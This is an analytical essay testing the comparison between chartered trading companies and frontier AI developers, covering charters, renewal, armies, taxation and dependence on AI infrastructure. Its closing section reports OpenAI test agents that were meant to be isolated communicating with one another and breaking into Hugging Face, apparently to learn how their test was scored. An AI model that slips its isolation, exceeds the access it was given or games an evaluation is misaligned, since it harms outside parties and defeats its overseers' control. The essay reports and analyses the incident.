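# Where the comparison between chartered companies and frontier AI developers fails

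## What chartered companies were and what the comparison claims

A chartered company was a business that a ruler or parliament created by charter, a formal grant that usually also gave it the sole right to trade with some part of the world. European governments relied on such companies for long-distance trade from the late sixteenth century into the nineteenth. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (Marcuzzi and Terzi, 2026) lists British companies with exclusive rights to trade with the East Indies, Russia, the Levant, North America and Africa. The two best known chartered companies are the English East India Company, which Elizabeth I chartered on December 31, 1600, and the Dutch East India Company (Vereenigde Oost-Indische Compagnie, or VOC), which the assembly of the Dutch republic set up in 1602 to combine the country's resources against Portugal and England.

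Both companies belonged to investors, under an arrangement that was new at the time. Merchants had usually pooled their money for a single voyage, split whatever came back, and answered for losses with everything they owned. *Company-states and the creation of the global international system* (Phillips and Sharman, 2020) describes the new form as a company legally separate from its owners, with a lasting stock of capital, professional managers, and losses limited to what each shareholder had put in. Such a company could keep trading after losing a fleet. The VOC worked this way from 1602 and the English company from 1657.

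Not all chartered companies governed people. Phillips and Sharman call those that did *company-states*, meaning companies that investors owned and ran for profit and that also held powers of government, such as making war, conducting diplomacy, collecting taxes and trying criminals. The VOC had the strongest navy between East Africa and the Americas in the seventeenth century, and by the late eighteenth its governor in Batavia (now Jakarta) ruled more people than lived in the Netherlands. Investor control was as essential to the type as military power. The kings of France, Denmark and Portugal founded formally similar companies but kept control of them. Investors stayed away or lost their money, and most of the ventures were short-lived.

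The English company received its charter in 1600 and its permanent capital in 1657. For a long time it had a modest presence in India, where it depended on the permission of the Mughal emperors. In 1757 its troops won the Battle of Plassey in Bengal, and in 1765 it forced the emperor to grant it the right to tax the province, which had 10 million people, twice the population of England. By 1800 it had a larger army than England did. Its finances had meanwhile collapsed, and Parliament rescued it and tightened supervision in stages. It stopped trading in 1833 and from then on only administered territory. After the Indian uprising of 1857, the British government took over the administration of India in 1858, and the company itself ended in 1874, after 274 years. Most of these dates and figures come from Swati Srivastava's archival study of the company's meetings, *Corporate Sovereign Awakening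 and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (2022).

Phillips and Sharman argue that governments granted these powers mostly out of weakness. Rulers around 1600 wanted a share of the Asian trade but lacked the money, ships and officials to pursue it. A company could supply all three at its investors' risk. It carried its own guns, so it did not have to buy protection, and it could tie up capital for years before earning a return. Companies were also often better than royal administrations at managing people who worked months away by sea, partly because they let them share in the profits. These advantages wore off after about 1750, as wars grew more expensive, ruling large populations cost more than it brought in, and European states learned to govern overseas for themselves.

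### The case for the comparison

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of ability. In late 2026 the main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Elon Musk's xAI is usually included. The blogger jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, counts three or four such organizations and argues that they resemble heavy industry more than most people realize, because they control land, electrical capacity, gas turbines and enormous amounts of computing power.

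William Dalrymple, who has written four books about the English company, made the broadest version of the comparison in a New York Times essay in August 2026, reprinted by the Indian newspaper DT Next. He argues that the big technology companies have begun to take on the attributes of states and are in many ways as powerful as the East India Company at its height. As evidence of control over choke points, he notes that the VOC carried about 72% of the seaborne trade around the Cape of Good Hope in the 1710s, and that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, now launches around three-quarters of everything sent into orbit. To compare influence at home, he notes that about 40% of members of Parliament once held East India Company stock, and that the biggest technology firms spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025. His most striking example is from Ukraine, where in 2022 Musk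 declined to provide coverage from SpaceX's Starlink satellite network near Russian-occupied Crimea, reportedly frustrating a Ukrainian naval drone operation. Dalrymple concedes that today's companies have no standing armies and have conquered no territory.

Allison Stanger's "The AI Raj", published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in September 2025 and named after British rule in India, compares how the companies gain power. It describes a company that began with a narrow licence to trade and gathered the powers of a government so gradually that few contemporaries noticed. Stanger thinks AI companies are repeating this much faster, with data pipelines and data centers in place of trading posts and armies: "What once took generations now takes quarters." The blog (Roughly) Daily quotes this passage and her main example, the so-called Department of Government Efficiency. Musk's cost-cutting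 office began in early 2025 with access to federal payment systems, supposedly to find waste, and within weeks there were reports that its staff could alter government databases. The Berkman Klein Center (2025), the Harvard institute where Stanger is a faculty associate, lists three routes by which she expects the change to proceed: control of information systems, the use of critical infrastructure as a weapon, and cryptocurrency that escapes public accountability. In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, Stanger (2026) returns to the comparison and says the new Raj is colonizing human knowledge itself.

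Simon Chesterman's review essay *Silicon Sovereigns* (January 2026) is about the movement of power over AI from public to private hands. He notes that by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI index was tracking. He mentions the East India Company in only a couple of sentences, as a measure of scale. He writes that the technology giants' power "rivals the role" the company occupied in the early nineteenth century, and that though they may lack its economic and military weight, their cultural and political influence is arguably greater.

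Other people have made the comparison in passing. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the Indian software company Zoho, has drawn it repeatedly, most recently after Google's parent Alphabet raised $32 billion in debt within 24 hours (Business Today, 2026). The journalist Karen Hao, author of *Empire of AI*, has discussed the likeness between the chartered company and OpenAI on a Goalhanger history podcast.

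Some of the numbers in these arguments are given too much weight. Dalrymple compares Nvidia's market value of over $5 trillion with Germany's gross domestic product, but market value reflects all of a company's expected future profits, while GDP measures one year's output. He also says the English company accounted for about three-quarters of the tonnage between Europe and Asia in the 1820s. Marcuzzi and Terzi publish what looks like the same figure but warn that it is an upper bound, because it covers all British trade with Asia at a time when the company had already lost its monopoly in India. Chesterman's statement that the company controlled half of global trade seems too high. Srivastava puts the *English* share of *Asian* trade at a third in 1780 and two-thirds in 1820. The company was enormous by any of these measures, but a claim that some firm today has reached the same percentage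 is weak support for the comparison.

Dalrymple and Stanger also disagree about the history, which matters for the forecast about AI companies. Stanger says the charter of 1600 permitted trading posts, negotiation and the defense of commercial interests, and "nothing more". Dalrymple says the company was entitled to found colonies and wage war from the start. Srivastava's reading of the charters, on which the company had some powers at the beginning and the crown granted others later, is closer to Dalrymple's. If that is right, the company did not simply drift into government, at least not in its first century. Anyone who expects AI companies to drift into public power the same way needs to explain what takes the place of those grants.

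The larger problem is that most of this evidence is not about frontier AI developers. Dalrymple's battlefield example is a satellite network, and Stanger's main example is a government office that Musk ran. Dalrymple's AI developer example is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, which he presents as a sign that the American state still has the upper hand. Lessons from SpaceX may also apply to OpenAI, but the comparison needs evidence that they do.

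Marcuzzi and Terzi are more careful on this point. Their paper, which is about SpaceX, bases the comparison on five features: companies that served both profit and state policy, a legal vacuum at the frontier, monopoly, a blurred line between public and private interests, and rivalry between states. They acknowledge that outer space has no inhabitants to conquer or tax. They also suggest that the same dynamics could apply to AI, but they don't develop that case.

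### The doubters

In *TiB 176*, a 2021 issue of his technology newsletter, Matt Clifford responded to an essay that compared the East India Company with Facebook. He doubted that the analogy was much help, because the two resemble states in different ways. The company's power came from its ability to use violence on a large scale within a particular territory, and Facebook's from its hold over information and public debate across borders. He also thought that people tend to overstate the power of large companies relative to governments, which can act decisively when their essential interests are at stake. His distinction between the two kinds of power is a good one, though it has become somewhat less clear. Dalrymple wrote in 2019 that modern companies thankfully have no private armies, but he now calls that "the innocent conclusion of a more innocent age", because technology firms have become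 so entangled with military operations. Supplying an army is still different from owning one, so Clifford's distinction holds to that extent.

Quinn Slobodian, a historian at Boston University, criticizes the wider vocabulary of empire in The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung*. He writes that calling the power of transnational companies an empire does no harm but "adds little analytically". One of his reasons is that the word suggests seamless domination from a center, when real empires relied on delegation and local middlemen. Another is that users in rich countries are not much like a conquered population, since more than half of Americans own part of these companies through shares, pensions or retirement accounts. He allows that the word may still be useful for rousing people.

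Slobodian's argument is a weaker objection to comparing AI developers with the East India Company than to calling them empires in general. Company-states were built on delegation, so a critic who compares AI developers with one is already following his advice to look at how empires worked. Slobodian does note that most scholars see the company-state as a superseded form. That is a fair warning, but it leaves open whether the form could return if the conditions that once favored it came back.

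Joshua Ehrlich, who wrote a book on the English company's use of knowledge, takes a position in between. Interviewed by Rohan Venkat for *CASI Deep Dive*, he called the company-state "a distinctive early modern entity" and declined to describe the company as the Google of its day. But he still draws one lesson from its history, about a company's need for legitimacy, which he has some reason to think companies still have. The English company had to justify its odd mixture of commerce and rule, and it did so partly by promising to spread learning. Critics got further by holding it to that promise than by dismissing the promise as a sham.

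### Comparing causes

The late nineteenth century provides some evidence of what happens when company-states are revived without the conditions that once supported them. European governments again wanted private money to pay for colonies, so they revived the old model in Africa, Southeast Asia and the South Pacific, in some cases copying the early charters word for word. Phillips and Sharman call the results anything from disappointing to farcical. The German companies in Africa and New Guinea and the British East Africa Company gave way to ordinary colonial rule within a few years, and others lingered on at a loss. Although the charters were much the same, states could by then rule distant territories themselves, and merchants no longer needed a private navy to keep off pirates.

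One way to test the comparison with AI developers is to take one feature of company power at a time, such as the army or the monopoly, and ask what caused it, what it led to, and whether that cause is present for AI developers today. If it is, the feature *carries over*, and the companies' history is some evidence about what comes next. If a different cause now plays a similar role, the feature *carries over in changed form*, and one has to work out which of the old consequences still follow. If neither kind of cause is present, even a striking likeness *misleads*.

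SpaceX illustrates why the cause of a company's dominance matters. Its share of the mass launched into orbit rose from below 10% in 2014 to close to 80% in 2025, which makes it about as dominant as the VOC ever was on the Cape route. It gained that share by learning to reuse rockets and by building Starlink, which gives it enough launches of its own to make reuse economical. Marcuzzi and Terzi call this monopoly "by design, and now by economic logic". The English company's hold on British trade with India, by contrast, was a legal monopoly that the state granted and enforced, and Parliament ended it in 1813. A legislature could not end SpaceX's lead the same way, because SpaceX has no such privilege to withdraw. A competitor that learns to land and refly its boosters might end it, but an observer who knew only that both companies dominated their routes would have no reason to watch for one.

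Marcuzzi and Terzi answer that a government that cannot do without a single supplier will go easy on it, however the supplier came to be the only one. They may well be right. If so, the cause the two firms share is the government's dependence, and with AI developers one should look for dependence more than market share.

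## Powers granted by charter and powers held by contract

The English East India Company had to ask a government for permission to begin, whereas a government today may find that it cannot do without an AI developer. In October 1599 Elizabeth I's Privy Council refused the London merchants the privileges they wanted because it did not want to endanger peace talks with Spain. According to *The Constitution of the First English East India Company*, a chapter of an older narrative history, the merchants put off their voyage for a year. After the talks failed, the queen gave her assent and the merchants got their charter.

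### What the charters granted

Elizabeth's charter turned 216 named people into a single legal body that could own land, go to court and outlive its members. Under the terms described in Ilbert's *The Government of India* (1922), the charter ran for fifteen years, and the Crown could end it on two years' notice if the trade did not profit the realm. If it did, the queen promised a new charter for another fifteen years, according to the abstract at British History Online.

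The powers in it were mostly commercial. The company got the sole right among English subjects to trade between the Cape of Good Hope and the Straits of Magellan, relief from customs duties on its first four voyages, and leave to send out six ships and six smaller vessels a year unless the navy needed them. It could also make by-laws for its members and staff, and punish breaches with fines or prison, as long as the by-laws agreed with English law. Ilbert points out that ordinary towns and trading corporations had much the same power. The company had no right to make war, coin money or govern territory. Those rights came in later grants, which Ilbert traces one by one:

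| Year | What the Crown added |
|---|---|
| 1609 | A charter without a fixed term, which the Crown could end on three years' notice if the trade harmed the nation |
| 1615 and 1623 | Power to punish serious crimes by its own people at sea, then on land, with a jury in capital cases |
| 1661 | Command of its forts, civil and criminal courts, warships, and war or peace with non-Christian peoples |
| 1669 | The island of Bombay, for £10 a year, with power to make laws for its inhabitants |
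| 1677 | Coinage at Bombay |
| 1683 | Power to raise troops and use martial law |
| 1686 | Power to appoint admirals and other naval officers |

This settles part of the disagreement between Stanger and Dalrymple about the early company. Stanger is roughly right about the charter of 1600, and Dalrymple is wrong that the company could wage war from the start. But kings granted the company its powers; it did not drift into them. It held most of them by 1661, almost a century before Plassey, though it was sometimes slow to use them. Its council at Madras only set up a high court under the 1661 charter in 1678. The company's ambitions were plain by 1689, when it resolved that its revenue "must make us a nation in India".

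The Dutch East India Company received nearly all its powers at once, in a charter of 1602 that ran for 21 years (Reynders 2009, *A Translation of the Charter of the Dutch East India Company*). East of the Cape of Good Hope, the company could make contracts with princes in the name of the States General, the assembly of the Dutch republic, build forts, appoint governors, keep armed forces and install judges. *The Rise of the Company-State*, a short commentary on the two charters, traces the company's double nature to this one article and describes it as an explicit power to wage war and conduct diplomacy. "Explicit" is a little strong, since the clause in Reynders's translation does not mention war, but the republic was at war with Spain, and it is hard to see what else the forts and soldiers were for. Another clause covers how to divide captured ships after an attack by the Spanish, the Portuguese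 or any other enemy.

The States General also kept some control. Governors, judges and soldiers swore loyalty both to the States General and to the company. The company had to submit their appointments for approval, and fleet commanders had to report in writing on each voyage. In return, the state could not use the company's ships or guns without its consent.

People at the time did not see any of this as giving sovereignty away. Phillips and Sharman explain that medieval rulers had long let towns, guilds and crusading groups hold powers of government, so lawyers already had a model to follow. A company held such powers on loan. The English charter of 1683, for example, let the company make war and peace in Asia but kept the king's right to intervene in both whenever he chose.

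### The price of renewal

Since the powers belonged to the ruler and usually had an end date, the ruler could charge for them again. The VOC paid 25,000 guilders for its first charter, and the States General invested that money back in the company. In 1647 the VOC paid 1.5 million guilders to renew the charter until 1672, according to About the North's *Verenigde Oostindische Compagnie*, an Australian web history. Towns and provinces also used renewals to bargain for favors, such as extra seats among the directors, according to the historian Femme Gaastra in the main chapter of the Nationaal Archief's *Introduction to the Archives of the Verenigde Oostindische Compagnie*. In wartime the States General sometimes asked for money or ships.

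English governments mostly asked for cheap loans in return for trading privileges. In 1698 the old East India Company offered to lend £700,000 for a monopoly secured by law. The government wanted £2 million, so it chartered a rival company of people willing to lend that much. The two companies had to merge, and an Act of 1707 extended the merged company's privileges to 1726 in return for another £1.2 million, interest-free. Further extensions followed in 1730 and 1744, and for the second the company lent more than £1 million at 3%.

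The threat of revocation was real too. In February 1693 the House of Commons asked the king to dissolve the company on three years' warning, "according to the Power reserved in their Charter". The resolution is reproduced by Linguistic DNA, a research project on early English texts. Around the same time the company forfeited its charter by forgetting to pay a new tax. Sir Josiah Child, who dominated the company, won the charter back with lavish bribes, on condition that the company accept further regulation.

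The bribes and the Dutch record are both reasons not to overrate renewal as a form of supervision. The VOC's charter promised investors their money back after ten years, but the directors ignored the promise and the States General backed them. Gaastra finds that the company's conduct in Asia hardly came up at renewals until late in the eighteenth century. For most of the two companies' lives, renewal was a good way to raise money, but it revealed little about what the companies were doing.

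### How AI developers get their powers

Founders create an American AI developer by filing a certificate of incorporation with a state, usually Delaware. Lawyers often call this certificate a charter, which makes AI developers sound more like chartered companies than they are. Delaware does not assess whether the business will benefit the country, and it grants no exclusive rights. The company lasts indefinitely unless its founders choose otherwise.

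Anthropic describes itself as a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's operating business took the same form in October 2025. In Delaware, the directors of such a company must balance shareholders' returns, the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation, and the interests of the people the company affects. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue the directors for failing to do so.

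The company also largely chooses how to word the benefit. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, compared Anthropic's certificates. The one from 2021 commits the company to developing advanced AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later ones replace this with "for the long term benefit of humanity". A company can make such a change by a vote of its board and shareholders, whereas the East India Company had to go to the king or Parliament to change its charter.

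Delaware can still revoke the certificate of a corporation that has abused its powers, but its attorney general has to prove the abuse in court, whereas Elizabeth I only needed to conclude that a company's trade was unprofitable to revoke its charter.

Government contracts are closer to a renewable grant. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. Such contracts expire, and an agency can decline to sign another. However, a developer that loses one keeps its models, other customers and legal existence, while a chartered company that lost its charter lost all right to trade. These agreements also do not let a developer tax, judge or fight anyone in the government's name.

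### Army commissions and company rules

Some recent arrangements resemble delegation but give companies no public powers. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its reserve, in a new unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief. The Army appointed them as individuals, and their rank gives their employers no authority over anybody. The VOC, by contrast, appointed its own officers, who exercised public powers as company employees under a double oath. Conflicts of interest are a reasonable worry, since a reserve officer may end up advising the Army on products that his own company sells, but that is an old problem in military purchasing and has little to do with charters.

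The rules that developers write for their models are a harder case. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and Anthropic a constitution, describing how their models should behave. Both companies also have usage policies that restrict what customers may do. No legislature asked for these particular rules, and they apply to everyone who uses the products. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) treats algorithmic systems in general as infrastructures of governance. It argues that neither Europe's rights-based approach nor America's decentralized one addresses who authorized those systems to govern.

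The closest parallel to a developer's usage policy in the companies' history is the by-law clause of 1600. By-laws bound people who had joined the company or worked for it, and Ilbert thinks they could hardly have gone further without courts and punishments to back them. A usage policy likewise binds customers who accept it, and the usual penalty is losing the account. But the developer needs no court to apply the policy, because the model can refuse a request, whether it comes from a student or a government department. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 was about limits of this kind. A developer's rules can stop a customer from doing something with a product, which is a real power when the product has no good substitute, but they cannot make anyone do anything, as a court at Madras could.

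### Dependence as a charter

*The Invisible Charter*, written for a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, makes the best case that a charter is unnecessary. It argues that AI developers supply models to countries that lack the means to audit, replicate or refuse them. As these countries' offices and firms come to depend on the models technically, the developers gain the power to set norms, and the countries eventually lose "cognitive sovereignty", roughly their control over how their own people think and decide. The paper calls this process the Dependency Erosion Pipeline and describes it as a much faster version of the East India Company's path from trade to rule. It proposes fairer access to compute, mandatory disclosure of how models behave, and systems that work together well enough to guarantee that a country can leave its supplier.

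Much of this is plausible, but it doesn't describe a charter, partly because a different party granted the power. Ilbert begins his history by saying that British authority in India came partly from the Crown and Parliament and partly from the Mughal emperor and other Indian rulers, whose concessions the company received or extracted. The charter governed the company's relations with England. It could not give the company the right to collect revenue in Bengal, which came from the grant the emperor was forced to make in 1765. A country that comes to rely on a foreign model is more like Bengal than England, so its reliance is better compared with the Indian concessions.

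Withdrawal also works differently. When a ruler withdrew a charter, the company suffered, but when an AI service stops, the country that relied on it suffers. Even if that dependence gives the developer powers like those a charter granted, the decision to end the arrangement may belong to the developer or its home government.

The argument also holds only if the dependence lasts. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026), a paper on overseeing AI that one uses but does not own, assumes that it will. In support, it cites work on data colonialism (the idea that companies now take data from human life much as empires took resources) and on imported technology in Africa that gets little local scrutiny. These are good reasons to expect unequal access to persist, but the paper doesn't test whether it will.

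Chartered companies also had power over people who refused their terms. An English merchant who traded in Asia without a license from the East India Company could lose his ship and cargo, and go to prison until he gave a £1,000 bond not to do it again. Thomas Skinner sent out a ship in 1657, when by his account the trade was open to all. The company's agents seized the ship, assaulted him, and took his warehouse and a small island he held off Sumatra. Years later the king's judges advised that English courts could compensate him for the assault and the goods, but not for the house or the island. Asians had even less choice. *Selected Documents on Eighteenth Century Anglo-Indian Legal History* reads the charter of 1661 as letting the company judge everyone who lived in its settlements, wherever they came from. In the Moluccas, the VOC destroyed clove trees on several islands so that the crop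 would grow only where it wanted.

A customer who refuses an AI developer's terms goes without the product or buys another. This may hurt a poor country, and there may be no other product as good. That is the strongest part of the paper's case. The people with the least choice are probably those who never deal with the developer, such as a job applicant whose prospective employer screens candidates with a model. But the employer chose to use the model, and is subject to local courts in a way that the company's agents off Sumatra were not.

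### What a government loses without a renewal date

Governments can put pressure on AI developers in many other ways. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) lists antitrust suits, fines, export controls, compulsory safety evaluations and even cutting firms off from state-backed electricity grids. In each case the government has to act first, find a legal basis and often defend it in court. With a fixed-term charter, the government could wait until the company had to ask for renewal, then demand payment or a new condition without accusing the company of anything.

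The importance of charter renewal is less clear than it seems. Parliament used the renewals of 1813, 1833 and 1853 to strip the East India Company of its trade and its control over appointments. But some of Parliament's most important interventions came between renewals. The company's privileges were not due to expire until 1780, yet Parliament made it pay £400,000 a year in 1767 and reorganized the government of Bengal in 1773. Legislators acted first because of a scandal and then because the company was going bankrupt. Congress can also intervene in an AI developer's business at any time, if its members can agree to do so.

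Lawmakers could also bring back something like a renewable grant. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that private bodies, authorized and overseen by government, certify developers that choose to take part. Certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits over what customers do with their models. The paper predicts that AI capabilities will spread to smaller developers that the state cannot easily see, so its proposal aims only for "a modicum of order". A government would again have a privilege it could withhold, though a developer could choose to operate without it.

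The charter is a misleading model of where AI developers get their power, because no government delegated that power to them and none can take it back by letting a charter expire.

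## Armies and territory compared with control of infrastructure

The English company used force to win the right to tax Bengal, and the taxes then paid for more force. Most of what made the company a ruler came from this cycle.

### From battle to revenue in Bengal

The Indian historian K. M. Panikkar called the Battle of Plassey "a transaction, not a battle". On June 23, 1757, about 3,000 company troops, two-thirds of them Indian, faced a Bengali army of around 50,000. They won largely because much of the other side did not fight. Mir Jafar, one of the Bengali commanders, had made a secret deal with the company. He stood aside and then became nawab, the ruler of the province. Bengal's bankers also paid the company more than £4 million to unseat the old nawab, according to the Lowy Institute's *Original corporate raiders*, a review of Dalrymple's history of the company.

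A later nawab, Mir Qasim, went to war with the company to win back control of the province, allied with the ruler of neighboring Awadh and the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam II. At Buxar in October 1764, about 7,000 company troops beat nearly 40,000 of theirs, according to the National Army Museum's *Armies of the East India Company*. The following August the emperor granted the company the *diwani*, the right to collect Bengal's taxes in his name. The historian Christina Welsch (2022), in *The Company's Sword*, calls the grant a prize that the company demanded for its victory. When Parliament put Warren Hastings, the company's first governor-general, on trial, he likewise said that the company's title to Bengal came "from the sword alone".

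A right to tax does not bring in money by itself. The economic historian Tirthankar Roy (2010), in *Rethinking the Origins of British India*, finds no dramatic rise in revenue just after 1765, and the famine of 1770 wiped out some of the early gains. Bengal's landlords collected from the peasants and owed the government a share, which many failed to pay. Earlier nawabs had sent armed men to frighten defaulters but had rarely taken their land. Between 1770 and 1793 the company set up courts that could settle who owned an estate, made estates easier to sell, and auctioned off those of landlords who fell behind, which gave landlords a good reason to pay on time.

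In 1796–97 the company spent 81% of the revenue of its three main territories on its military. That was not unusual in India at the time. Roy puts the share at about 80% in the lands of the Peshwa, who led the Marathas, the company's strongest rivals. But the company's revenue kept growing, from about £3 million in 1764 to £8 million in 1800 and £21 million in 1853, while the combined income of the Indian states fell. Indian rulers often paid their commanders with land or tax rights, so a long war left them with less to tax. The company paid regular wages and could borrow against its taxes. Its debt rose from 1.2 times its yearly revenue in 1793 to more than three times in 1809.

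The company was also lucky to hold Bengal, which yielded about £52 of revenue per square mile in 1795, against £14 in Mysore four years later. But the nawabs had held the same rich land without becoming the strongest power in India, so Roy stresses how the company collected its taxes. Douglas Peers's *Between Mars and Mammon*, a study of the company's armies in the 1820s and 1830s, describes a cycle in which land revenue paid for the troops and the troops kept the country quiet enough to tax.

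The army grew with the revenue, from 3,000 men at Plassey to 35,000 in 1779 and 153,000 in 1808. Popular accounts often give higher numbers for the early years. For 1803, the Lowy Institute's review gives nearly 200,000 men and *Open* magazine's article *The First Predator* gives 260,000. Both are probably too high for that date, because Roy's figure of 153,000 comes from a parliamentary report and Welsch also counts just over 150,000 in 1805.

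The company's army eventually reached about 250,000 men. According to a gazetteer entry reproduced by The Victorian Web, it had 249,399 in 1845, of whom only 13,715 were European. That April the House of Commons voted for a British army of 100,011 men, excluding those in India, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Another 28,112 of the queen's troops were serving in India, so the company's army was nearly twice the size of Britain's own.

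The company also gained power over Indian rulers it left on their thrones, by selling them protection. After Buxar it let the nawab, Awadh's ruler, keep his state. By the late 1780s he was paying the company about three-quarters of his revenue for his defense. Payments that large left rulers like him unable to afford an army of their own, and their treaties restricted what they could do with one. A nineteenth-century British writer remarked that without the company's troops the nawab could not have collected "a rupee of revenue". Awadh depended on a service whose supplier could more or less set the price. This is the closest the company's history comes to what people fear from AI developers, but Awadh could not change suppliers, because the company had soldiers there to prevent it.

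### Mann's two kinds of power, and Strange's

The sociologist Michael Mann's 1984 essay *The autonomous power of the state* distinguishes two kinds of state power. *Despotic power* is the ability of rulers to act without negotiating with the rest of society. *Infrastructural power* is the ability to reach into society and carry out decisions across the whole territory. An emperor who can execute a courtier on a whim may be unable to tax a village a month's journey away. A modern democracy has less despotic power, but it can deduct income tax from most people's wages. In Bengal the company began with plenty of despotic power, and its land courts and auctions gave it more infrastructural power.

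Mann was writing about states, and he ties both despotic and infrastructural power to a central authority over a territory, which no AI developer has. Writers who apply "infrastructural power" to companies use it more narrowly, to mean the influence a firm has because others cannot easily do without the systems it runs. A tax office can reach people who want nothing to do with it, while a software firm reaches its customers and, through them, the people they deal with.

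The political economist Susan Strange's concept of *structural power* fits companies better. It is the ability to shape the framework in which others make their choices, whereas *relational power* is the ability to make others do what they would rather not do. Strange looked for structural power in four areas: security, production, finance and knowledge. Marcuzzi and Terzi use her distinction to explain SpaceX, which they think has a commanding position in all four. They write that the American government can seek the company's cooperation but cannot compel it.

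AI developers clearly have some power of this sort over knowledge. If a developer decides that its model will not discuss a subject, that decision affects the work of everyone who relies on the model. But nearly every large firm has a little structural power, and Strange's concept does not measure how much a customer would lose by leaving.

*Technopolarity* (2023), a short paper by the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, goes much further, describing the largest technology companies as "sovereign actors" in digital space whose power rests on data, algorithms and servers rather than territory and armies. The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country*, which answers an earlier version of this idea, points out that governments can restrict or break up technology companies, which cannot do the same to governments. Eurasia Group is right that these companies make rules for very large numbers of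 people, but it is odd to call a company sovereign if a government can break it up.

### How a firm gains influence without force

Control of infrastructure usually starts with a product that is cheap or free. Maha Rafi Atal (2021) explains in *The Janus Faces of Silicon Valley* that after the financial crisis of 2007–09 investors were willing to fund unprofitable technology firms because they expected the firms to grow until they dominated a market.

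The product then becomes part of how people work. A ministry might begin by letting its staff summarize letters with an AI model. Two years later, it has connected the model to its case files and written hundreds of instructions that work well with that particular model. It has probably also left a few posts unfilled. Changing suppliers would mean testing everything again, getting a new security approval and accepting more mistakes for a while. The ministry can still leave, but its officials will put up with a lot from the supplier before they do.

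At that point the firm can raise its price, retire the version the ministry relies on, restrict what customers may do, or stop the service. Atal gives two examples from an earlier generation of companies. When Google was buying the advertising firm DoubleClick in 2007, it told American regulators that it did not intend to merge the two companies' user data. The commitment was not binding, and Google merged the data the following year.

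Her other example is Facebook, which weakened its privacy standards over its users' protests once it dominated social networking. It had tried to do this earlier, when it had more competition, and failed. Since the same company wanted the same change both times, this is quite good evidence that the influence depends on customers having nowhere else to go.

Businesses that build their products on someone else's system are the most exposed. In *Mark Zuckerberg Runs a Nation-State, and He's The King*, Farrell, Levi and O'Reilly note that Facebook can upend the business models of companies that depend on it. Atal adds that some of those companies are also its competitors.

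### When the supplier withdraws

In June 2025, the chief executive of Windsurf, a startup that makes a coding tool, said Anthropic had cut off nearly all of the startup's direct access to several Claude models with less than five days' notice, TechCrunch reported. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf for $3 billion, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI.

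Windsurf bought some Claude capacity from other cloud companies and offered its users Google's Gemini model at a discount. The tool kept working, though customers who preferred Claude were worse off for a few weeks. Anthropic restored access in July, after OpenAI's purchase had fallen through and another company had bought Windsurf. Losing access at five days' notice is a serious threat to a young firm in a crowded market, but Windsurf could survive it because other companies sold close enough substitutes.

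Microsoft has withdrawn services from a military customer in wartime. In August 2025, during the war in Gaza, the Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and in September the company disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. By then, according to the newspaper, the unit had already moved as much as 8,000 terabytes of recordings out of Microsoft's data center in the Netherlands and planned to use Amazon's cloud. If that is right, Microsoft could not end the surveillance by withdrawing its services.

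Some customers have no substitute. In 2025, during a quarrel with Elon Musk, President Trump threatened to cancel SpaceX's government contracts. Musk replied by threatening to retire the Dragon capsule, which Marcuzzi and Terzi point out would have cut the American government off from the International Space Station. SpaceX launched 94% of the mass the country sent to orbit that year, and they cite an estimate that it is about ten years ahead of its competitors. For a few hours, Musk had more leverage over Washington than Anthropic had over Windsurf, though neither he nor Trump carried out his threat.

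For now, an AI developer's customers are in a position more like Windsurf's than NASA's, because several companies sell models of similar quality. That would change if one developer pulled far ahead of the others.

Sometimes a government is behind the restriction. The Week's article mentions that Apple withdrew a Koran app at the request of the Chinese government. Because Beijing controlled Apple's access to the Chinese market, it could use Apple's control of the app store to restrict users. A customer abroad may therefore have to worry about the supplier's government as much as the supplier.

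### Could AI models supply the force?

In all of these cases, the firm's strongest move was to stop providing something, which is different from coercive power, the ability to make others obey by force or the threat of it. Some products from AI developers can now carry out attacks, which makes it difficult to apply to these developers the usual view that technology companies have no coercive power. Clifford relied on that view when he distinguished Facebook from the East India Company.

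In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of its agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. A brief independent investigation, published in August by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had been communicating with one another, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

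So a developer can own large numbers of systems that can break into another company's computers, but it is much less clear that this gives the developer any power over others. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI ordered or wanted the attack, and the company could hardly use it to threaten anybody. The attack's main result for OpenAI has been trouble with the authorities. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued the company in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

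The East India Company's army did not always obey it. In 1809, Welsch writes, more than 90% of the white officers in the company's southern territories mutinied to try to overthrow the governor. John Malcolm, one of the most energetic defenders of military rule in India, wrote in 1830 that "this Army is our safety and our danger". The company's Indian regiments began the uprising of 1857 that ended its rule. Coercive power depends on soldiers or machines that obey, and OpenAI's agents were not obeying OpenAI.

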